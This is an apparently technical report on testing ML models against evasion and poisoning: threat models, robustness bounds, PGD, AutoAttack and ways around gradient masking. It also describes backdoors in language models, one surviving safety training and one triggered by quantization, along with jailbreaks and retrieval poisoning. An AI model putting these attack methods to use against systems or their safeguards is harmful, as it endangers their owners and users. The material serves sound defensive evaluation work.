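# Verifying machine-learning systems against evasion and poisoning attacks during development

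## Evasion, poisoning and the kinds of evidence about them

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output, or one that the attacker chose. A poisoning attack happens earlier, corrupting training data or a ready-made component so that a model built from them misbehaves. Both are possible because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than programmed rules. Both can succeed against a model that does well on ordinary accuracy tests, so developers have to look for them separately. Verification means gathering evidence that a defence against such attacks does what its makers claim.

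*Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the known attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can change (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

### How developers build a model, and where attacks enter

To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect past e-mail messages, each correctly labelled as spam or legitimate. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the messages through the function and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process many times. Afterwards the developers measure accuracy on a test set of labelled messages that they held back from training. If the accuracy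 is good enough, they deploy the filter, which then predicts a label for each new, unlabelled message.

The developer of a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first pre-trains it on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tunes it on much smaller sets of example answers and human judgements. Other companies may fine-tune the model again and connect it to their own documents or software. The company that ships a product may therefore never have seen most of the model's training data.

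Evasion attacks come at the end of this process, through the inputs of the deployed model. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker may be able to tamper with the examples, their labels, the weights or the training code. For example, publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses for users to download from, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The two stages can overlap, because if a spam filter retrains every week on the mail it received, a message sent to the deployed filter today is training data next week.

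### The forms of attack

In the standard example of evasion, Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on real road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In many laboratory versions, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice, but the definition does not require this. Outside of images, the constraint is often different. For example, a malicious program altered to evade a detector must still run. Vassilev and colleagues classify the closest equivalent for language models separately, as direct prompting attacks. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass the developer's restrictions on the model's output. As with the road sign, the attacker manipulates the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

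Poisoning has several forms, which differ mainly in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to disturb.

Availability poisoning degrades the whole model until it is useless. Nelson and colleagues showed this in 2008 by training a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages, a fault that leads people to switch a filter off. Such a crude attack usually shows up in standard accuracy figures, though possibly only after the training run has been completed and paid for.

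Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one input or a few. Suppose an attacker wants a particular malicious program to get past a malware classifier. If the attacker can add labelled examples to the training set, adding a few similar programs labelled "harmless" may be enough. The classifier learns the wrong answer for that program but stays accurate on nearly everything else, so its overall accuracy hardly changes.

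In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later work used physical objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers for face recognition. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger. Backdoors are hard to detect because an ordinary test set contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can get a perfect score on it.

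In clean-label poisoning, which can apply to any of these forms, the attacker supplies training examples but does not control their labels. Malware classification often works this way. Anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects suspicious software, and anti-virus signatures or another outside process then supply the label. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples under this restriction, but they consider it the more realistic assumption. A reviewer who makes the most obvious check, comparing each example with its label, may find every label correct and miss the attack.

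Finally, an attacker can tamper with the weights instead of the data. They might publish a useful pre-trained model that contains a backdoor, for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training. A developer who downloads the model cannot find the backdoor by examining the fine-tuning set, because it is in the weights. In another variant, the harmful behaviour appears only after the user quantizes the model, that is, stores its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A developer who tests only the full-precision version before shipping the quantized one will miss it.

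Classifications also differ on attacks against retrieval-augmented generation, a design used in many products, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to a language model's input. An attacker who slips a document into the store can steer the answers, and in one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a single document was enough. They call this "knowledge base poisoning" but list it under indirect prompt injection, their heading for attacks through outside material that a model reads while in use. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), instead defines data poisoning to include data used during retrieval or inference (the running of a finished model), and uses "indirect prompt injection" only for instructions hidden in such data. A false statement planted in a company's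 document store is therefore data poisoning under the draft and indirect prompt injection under the NIST scheme.

Because of this disagreement, a supplier's report of tests "against data poisoning" may or may not cover corrupted retrieval data. Poisoning in the narrower sense concerns only what goes into building the model, and corrupted retrieval data is a hostile input. Such corruption leaves the training set and the weights untouched, so inspecting them will not reveal it.

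### The threat model

No model is secure against every attacker, because someone who can rewrite the weights at will can make the model produce any output. A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a specific one. If a tester tries to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign and it outputs "yield" instead, the attack succeeds under the first goal but fails under the second.

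Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges between two extremes. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and, in the definition that Vassilev and colleagues use, also knows the training data and any defences in place. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers start with white-box access, and testers assume it mainly to find out how the system performs in the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than it seems to, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, use full access to that model to work out an attack, and then try the same input on the real target, where it often works too.

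Capability covers the parts of the system within the attacker's reach: training examples, their labels, weights, source code, inputs, or just the right to send queries. The attack budget then says how much the attacker may do with that reach. For poisoning it is usually a number or a share of training examples. For black-box evasion it may be a number of queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand. For changes to an image the budget is a distance. Write *x* for the original image, *x′* for the altered one and *d* for a way of measuring the difference between them. The attacker may then use any *x′* for which

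*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit. Common choices for *d* are the largest change to any single pixel value (written ℓ∞), the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) and the number of values changed (ℓ0).

The choice of threat model matters. Suppose one allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This permits a faint haze over the whole picture but not a black sticker, which changes a small area by a large amount. A model could withstand every permitted change and still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

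### What an attack or a proof can establish

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. (CEN/CENELEC use "control" only for measures that contain the consequences, and have separate terms for prevention and detection.) Adversarial training is a widely used control against evasion, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and include them with their correct labels. A record that a team did this shows that the control exists, but evidence that it works has to come from other sources, such as attacks on the finished model. Similarly, to learn whether a filter for suspicious training examples works, someone has to plant known poisoned examples and count how many get through.

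A model is robust on an input *x* if it gives the right answer for every *x′* within the budget. A single *x′* with a wrong answer disproves robustness, and anyone can check it by running the model. A search that finds no such *x′* doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed one. The record of published defences gives reason to suspect this. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that held against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 broken by one project. Even a competent search covers only the attacks known at the time.

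Failed attacks still provide some evidence that a model is secure. If skilled people with full access attacked a model for weeks without success, a casual attacker will probably fail too. Vassilev and colleagues make roughly this argument for testing before deployment, saying that it can make attacks require more effort than many attackers will put in. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried, with what access and for how long, details that a bare "no vulnerabilities found" leaves out.

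Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. This removes the doubt about whether a search missed an attack within that set, including attacks nobody has thought of. A proof about the faint haze does not cover stickers, or a camera that views the sign from an angle.

Poisoning adds a complication because verifiers must check both whether the training process would still produce a sound model if some of the data were bad, and whether somebody poisoned the model being verified. If a poison planted in a trial run works, that shows the training process is vulnerable, but not whether anyone poisoned that model.

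For evasion, attacks and proofs combine into a single useful statement. Fix the model, the budget and a set of test inputs. Certified robust accuracy is the share of those inputs that the tester can prove the model classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried. The true robust accuracy, the share on which no permitted attack whatever would succeed, lies between them:

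certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

This follows from the definitions. If a proof is sound, the input it covers is safe, so every proved input is truly robust. If no permitted attack can succeed on an input, the attacks the tester tried must have failed on it, so every truly robust input is among the survivors.

Suppose a team has 100 test images. It proves 40 of them safe and breaks 35, including any the model misclassifies without an attack. The remaining 25 are undecided because the team found neither a proof nor an attack. Certified robust accuracy is 40%, and empirical robust accuracy is 65%, since 65 images were not broken. The true figure ranges from 40% if all 25 undecided images are vulnerable to 65% if none are.

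Further attacks and proofs can only narrow the gap. If a better attack breaks 10 of the undecided images and a better proof method shows that another 5 are safe, the range shrinks to between 45% and 55%. A weaker set of attacks that broke only 5 images would have given the same model an empirical figure of 95%. Ranking models by empirical robust accuracy alone is therefore risky, because the model with the higher score may have been tested with a weaker attack. The ranking is reliable on a given test set when one model's certified figure exceeds the other's empirical figure. Even then, it applies only to those 100 images, and an estimate for images in general has a sampling error of up to about ten percentage points either way.

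The same reasoning applies to poisoning if the budget is a number of bad training examples and the proof covers every way of choosing them. For the largest models, the lower bound is mostly missing. Vassilev and colleagues write that formal verification needs more research before it scales to the large models in use today. Without a proof, the certified lower bound is zero, and a tester who reports that 95% of hostile inputs failed has given only an upper bound.

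## How the assumed attacker determines the result

Every robustness figure depends on which changes the tester lets the attacker make, and the same model can pass under one set of changes and fail under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the error rate of a classifier *f* under attack as

*R*(*f*; *S*) = E [ max over *r* in *S* of loss(*f*(*x* + *r*), *y*) ].

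Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label and *S* is the set of allowed changes *r*. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over inputs. The attacker picks the worst allowed change for each input, so *R* is the error rate under attack and the true robust accuracy is 1 − *R*. Enlarging *S* can raise this error rate but never lower it. Often, though, neither of two sets contains the other, and a good result on one is then weak evidence of a good result on the other.

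### The same decision under two budgets

The result can depend on whether the attacker's budget limits the largest change to any one coordinate (ℓ∞) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). For example, suppose a model accepts an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) when the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5 is positive. The input (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.3, so the model accepts it.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12, the attacker may change each number by up to 0.12. Lowering the first and raising the second by that amount reduces the score by 2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.12 = 0.36. The new score is −0.06, and the model rejects the input.

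An ℓ2 budget of 0.12 limits the two changes jointly. The most damaging combination it allows is directly against the weights, by about −0.107 and +0.054. This lowers the score by 0.12 × √(2² + 1²), or about 0.27, and leaves it at 0.03, so the decision is safe.

"Robust to changes of 0.12" is therefore false for this input under the ℓ∞ norm and true under the Euclidean norm. The ℓ∞ attacker can make larger changes, since moving both numbers by 0.12 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 0.17. With *n* numbers, that length can reach √*n* times the ℓ∞ budget. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. The budget also depends on the scale of the values, since a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A supplier's reported budget is therefore unclear unless the report also gives the norm and the scale.

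### Changes that norms miss

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content intact but changes many pixel values by large amounts. A norm budget large enough to allow the rotation would also allow changes that ruin the picture. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that no norm budget describes the set of an image's rotations, although a tester can limit the angle instead. A limit on the change per pixel also excludes stickers on road signs and eyeglasses made to fool face recognition.

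An attacker who modifies malware needs the result to be a working program. A detector typically converts an app into a list of numerical features, such as the permissions it requests, and classifies that list. A tester can easily compute a change to the features that fools the classifier, but there may be no app that has those features and still runs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) therefore sets four constraints on attacks in the problem space, meaning attacks on the real object. The attacker can use only the transformations available for that kind of object. The altered program must keep its original behaviour. The alteration must survive the defender's preprocessing, which might remove code that never runs. The result must also be plausible to someone who inspects it.

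A test on features alone may therefore report an attack that nobody could turn into an app. It may also miss a real attack, because malware authors can add large amounts of harmless code and have no reason to keep the total change small. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 of them focused on malware, and many of those considered only changes to features. Research on functional attacks against Android malware detectors continues, for example in *DroidBreaker* (2026).

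Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted attacker receives an input and must alter it undetectably. Another may alter it visibly as long as the content survives. Others can start from any input, but the result must look genuine to a person or carry a required payload, such as working malware. The least restricted can submit anything. As an example of visible alteration, they describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen, and pirates do use such tricks. A test that allows only faint pixel changes covers only the most restricted attacker, so it provides little evidence about how well this filter would stop pirates.

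Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that norm budgets are both too weak and too strong, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and few can set every pixel. They defend robustness within these budgets as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They also argue that nobody can formally specify when two inputs mean the same to a person, and that if a second model judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both models at once. This is a good argument for rejecting a model that fails under a small norm budget, but it doesn't justify accepting one that passes.

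### Several kinds of change, and unforeseen ones

Tramèr and Boneh proved that training against several kinds of change cannot always produce a classifier that resists all of them. They constructed a task with two classes in which one strong feature usually matches the label, while many weak features each lean slightly towards it. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features at once and reverse what they indicate, but can hardly move the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, can flip the strong feature but has little effect if it spreads the same budget over the weak ones. A classifier that resists one attacker therefore has to rely on the features that the other controls. For suitable budgets, every possible classifier has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

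Because the task is artificial and the proof does not apply to real images, Tramèr and Boneh also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 test images. A model trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 classified 71.0% of them correctly under ℓ∞ attacks. When the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Training on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image raised this to 61.1%. Accuracy could have reached 66.2% if resisting ℓ∞ changes did not conflict with resisting ℓ1 changes, so the conflict was present but much milder than in the constructed task.

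They got similar results when they paired ℓ∞ noise with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The model trained only on noise fell to 8.7% accuracy, and joint training raised this to 65.7%. They then let the attacker mix the two, for instance by using half of each budget on one image, and the jointly trained model dropped to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixing the attacks lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing each attack separately would have missed these failures.

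A developer can't train against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how well defences carry over to such attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of an image, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. For each attack, they add up a model's accuracy at six strengths, divide by the total of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved at the same strengths, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its developers had known about the attack.

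They adversarially trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives results for some of these models, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score against the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
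| Against ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks it had not included, but raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 made the model worse against the reserved attacks while improving its ℓ∞ score by 17 points. A developer who chose between these models by their ℓ∞ scores would have picked the weaker one against an unpredictable attacker. Even the best model in the table reached only about half the robustness that training against each attack could achieve.

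The strength of an attack also mattered. One model trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist slight elastic warping but failed under stronger warping. The benchmark works only if developers leave its six attacks out of training, as Kang and colleagues ask. If a team trains on simulated fog, for example, its fog score no longer measures performance on an unforeseen attack.

### Go programs and attackers who retrain

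In the board game Go, the rules already allow an attacker to play any legal move and nothing else, so testers don't need to choose a norm. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, which the opponent surrounds and captures. One of the researchers learned this "cyclic" attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

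*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was adding positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training, which its developer had been doing since December 2022. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability.

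They then trained new attackers against each defended program. These attackers could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights, which is usually called gray-box access. The results depend on how much the defender searches before each move, measured in "visits" to possible positions. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's wins (%) | Defender's visits per move |
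|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 97 | 4,096 |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | New attack, not cyclic | 91 | 512 |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65 | 4,096 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 56 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the rounds | 42 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 81 | 512 |
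| Nine rounds of training | The same separately trained attack | 4 | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 78 | 65,536 |

KataGo's own adversarial training produced a version that never lost to the original attacker. A tester who used only that attacker would have reported complete success. Training a new attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train its target for the non-cyclic attack, and less than 5% for the separately trained cyclic attack.

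The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, that separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Whether the defended program counts as robust depends on how much computing power each side may use, so a threat model for such a system needs to state these limits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power and that finding new attacks was the bottleneck. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

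### Who can change the training data

For poisoning, the attacker chooses among altered training sets instead of altered inputs. Write *D* for the clean training set and *B*(*D*) for all the versions of it that the attacker could produce. The worst case is then

max over *D′* in *B*(*D*) of the error of the model trained on *D′*.

The operations an attacker is allowed matter as much for poisoning as the norm does for evasion. Suppose a spam filter classifies mail from a given sender by majority vote over its training examples, of which seven are labelled "spam" and four "legitimate". If an attacker adds two examples labelled "legitimate", the vote becomes seven to six and the filter still classifies the mail as spam. Deleting two spam examples makes the vote five to four, which gives the same result. Relabelling two spam examples as legitimate makes it five to six and reverses the decision.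 If the attacker can only send in more spam, which a reviewer then labels correctly, no number of messages will reverse it.

Adding, deleting and relabelling examples require different kinds of access. Anyone who can post on a website may be able to add text to a dataset collected from the web. Relabelling may take a dishonest contractor, and deletion may take access to the storage or a way to get pages removed from the web. Testers also need to say how they count changes. If only additions and deletions count as operations, relabelling an example takes one of each, so a limit of 100 operations allows at most 50 relabelled examples.

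The poisoning budget can be a share of the training set or a fixed number of examples. A fixed share allows more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, so 0.1% is 1,000 examples in a set of a million and a million examples in a set of a billion. A share suits cases in which the attacker controls some fraction of the contributors. A count is better when each poisoned example takes the attacker effort, since that effort doesn't depend on how much clean data the developer has. In experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested, so an easy attack may involve only a tiny percentage of a large training set. If a team tests only at 0.1% of a billion documents, it learns what an attacker with a million documents could do but not whether one with a few hundred could succeed.

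### How much access to assume

Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. White-box testing assumes the attacker has full access to the model, which shows how the system does in the worst case. This assumption is also practical because a model may not stay secret. Weights can leak, employees leave, and a company may later publish a model it once kept private. A white-box result remains valid after the model is exposed, unlike a result that relied on secrecy.

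The Go experiments give some support to both sides. The cyclic attack was developed against the open-source KataGo but also worked against the closed-source programs Golaxy and FineArt, so keeping those programs private did not protect them. However, preventing the attacker from training against the vision-transformer program would have made the attack on it much weaker. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against it, the attacker won 78%, even though the program was searching 65,536 visits.

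Gilmer and colleagues argue that research should start from realistic attackers. In their view, most papers on defences had studied abstract games that corresponded to no specific security problem. They ask anyone who studies a game for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker that fit its rules. They also ask who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender builds first, the model has to withstand whatever the attacker invents afterwards.

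This criticism is compatible with white-box testing because it mainly concerns what the attacker can submit, not what the attacker knows. Someone testing a malware detector can use its weights to search for attacks and still count only working programs as successes. This combination seems the best default for judging a security control, since it doesn't rely on secrecy or count impossible inputs.

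A company with many possible attacks to consider still has to decide which to test first, and here cost and access matter more. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way of ranking them. The system's owner names a particular attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about what that person can reach and how much damage various failures would cause. For each attack, the method multiplies the relevant answers into a feasibility score, which it rescales to run from 0 to 1 across all the attacks considered. It then combines this with success rates from published research:

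likelihood = feasibility × success rate,

risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact, capped at 10.

It calculates separate likelihoods for the digital and physical versions of an attack, then combines them into the overall likelihood that at least one succeeds, assuming the two are independent. For example, likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. An impact of 0.8 then gives a risk of 4.8.

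In one of six trials on real systems, the attacker posed as a buyer on a shopping site that uses machine learning to rank product reviews. Submitting variants of a review and watching where the site placed them had the highest risk, 5.98, followed by training a substitute model on public reviews, at 5.59. Attacks meant to slow the system down scored below 3. The method assigns white-box attacks a risk of zero when the attacker sees only the system's decisions.

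Three experts in adversarial machine learning gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, but they had seen the results before rating them, which makes agreement more likely. The success rates are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from research papers and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. The method rescales feasibility within each system, so the scores are better suited to ranking attacks on one system than to comparing systems.

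When Shapira and colleagues update the scores after a defence, they multiply the old risk by the attack's new success rate, although the old risk already includes the earlier rate. If adversarial training cuts an attack's success from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but this calculation reduces it by 70%. The ranking also holds only for the attacker named in the questionnaire. If the review model's weights leaked, the white-box attacks that had scored zero would become possible, and the owner would have to run the assessment again.

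## Testing classifiers with simulated evasion attacks

Testers cannot try every combination of changes to an image with 150,000 values, so a figure for empirical robust accuracy is only as reliable as their search for changes that cause misclassification.

### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it both to attack classifiers and to train more robust ones in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

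1. Start from the original input *x*, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss for the correct label *y*, and its gradient with respect to the input. The gradient has one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Move every input value by a small amount α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
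4. Project the result back into the budget: if a value has moved further than ε from its original, reset it to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then restart from other random points.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, *L* for the loss and Π for the projection, one round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

The model from the earlier example accepts an input when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5 is positive. The attacker starts from the input (0.6, 0.4), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 and a step of 0.08, and lowers the first value and raises the second to get a rejection. The first step reaches (0.52, 0.48), where the score is 0.06 and the model still accepts. The second step would reach (0.44, 0.56), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it to (0.48, 0.52). The score there is −0.06, so the attack succeeds. This model is linear, so its gradient never changes.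 In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so PGD recomputes it at every step.

Such a search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though another input within the budget has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues examined this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

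### Smallest changes, queries and substitutes

PGD needs a budget in advance. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change δ that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*.

For the linear model, the smallest such change is just over 0.3 / (2 + 1) = 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm and just over 0.3 / √5 ≈ 0.134 under the Euclidean norm, so a budget of 0.12 changed the decision only under the ℓ∞ norm. Once a tester has this distance for every test input, robust accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds that budget. For a neural network, the search may miss the smallest change, so the measured distances and the robust accuracy computed from them are upper bounds on the true values.

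Other attacks need no access to the weights. If the model returns a score for each class, an attacker can change a random patch of the image, keep the change if the correct class's score falls, and try again. Square Attack does this with square patches. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move towards the original image in small steps, checking that the label stays wrong.

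A transfer attack, in which the attacker runs PGD on a substitute model, is usually weaker than a direct attack on the target. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained kept more than 64% accuracy against transferred attacks, so a tester who used only these would have overestimated its robustness by about 18 percentage points. Weaker attackers are still worth studying separately, because a defence that fails under white-box attack might hold against an attacker with less access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) made that argument and tested nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength.

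### AutoAttack and RobustBench

With PGD, the tester has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss;
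- APGD with a loss of their own, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The first three use 100 steps per run. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after all four.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and has preset checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

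The second loss is included because cross-entropy can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and cross-entropy first converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 3 for the correct class and 1 and 0 for two others, which gives the correct class a probability of 84%. Multiplying all the scores by 50 changes no decision, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this fault. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack estimated its robustness much more accurately.

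Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem by dividing one gap between scores by another:

DLR = − (*z*ᵧ − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct class. In the example it is −2/3 before and after the multiplication. In their tests on 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. APGD with the same loss left 54.0%, and APGD with DLR left 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore mattered much more than the better choice of steps.

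Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its best-known list is for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. In April 2026 the top model on that list classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack, while an ordinary model scored 94.78% and 0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best figures were 75.22% and 42.66%. The top CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024 and was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cited the ranking in June. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts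 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024.

For one of these models, the developers proved 32.24% of the test images safe, and AutoAttack failed to break 32.64%. The attack can therefore have missed a weakness on at most 0.4% of the images. The list gives no such lower bound for the top models, so 73.71% could be well above the true figure.

### Why a search misses weaknesses

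The simplest reason an attack fails against a vulnerable model is that it takes too few steps. In the linear example, three steps of 0.02 use only half the budget and leave the score at 0.12, so the model would seem to resist the attack. But more steps do not help if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

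A more serious problem is gradient masking, where the model has no gradients useful for an attack but harmful inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this, and an attack for each.

Some defences contain an operation with no usable gradient. A common design passes the image through a cleaning step *g*, such as removing noise, before the classifier *f*. If *g* rounds values or makes other abrupt changes, the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) may be zero or meaningless. But the cleaned image looks much like the original, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The attacker can run the complete system forwards and, when computing the gradient, pretend that *g* leaves its input unchanged:

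∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇ *f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*).

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If *g* changes the image more, the attacker can use a smooth function that imitates it.

Other defences randomly resize, crop or otherwise transform each input. The gradient for one random transformation may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random transformations at each step to find changes that work for most of them.

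Defences in the third group run a long calculation on the input, such as an optimisation loop that looks for the nearest "natural" image. Gradients vanish or explode as they pass back through so many operations. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching over a different set of variables that produce only images the loop would leave unchanged.

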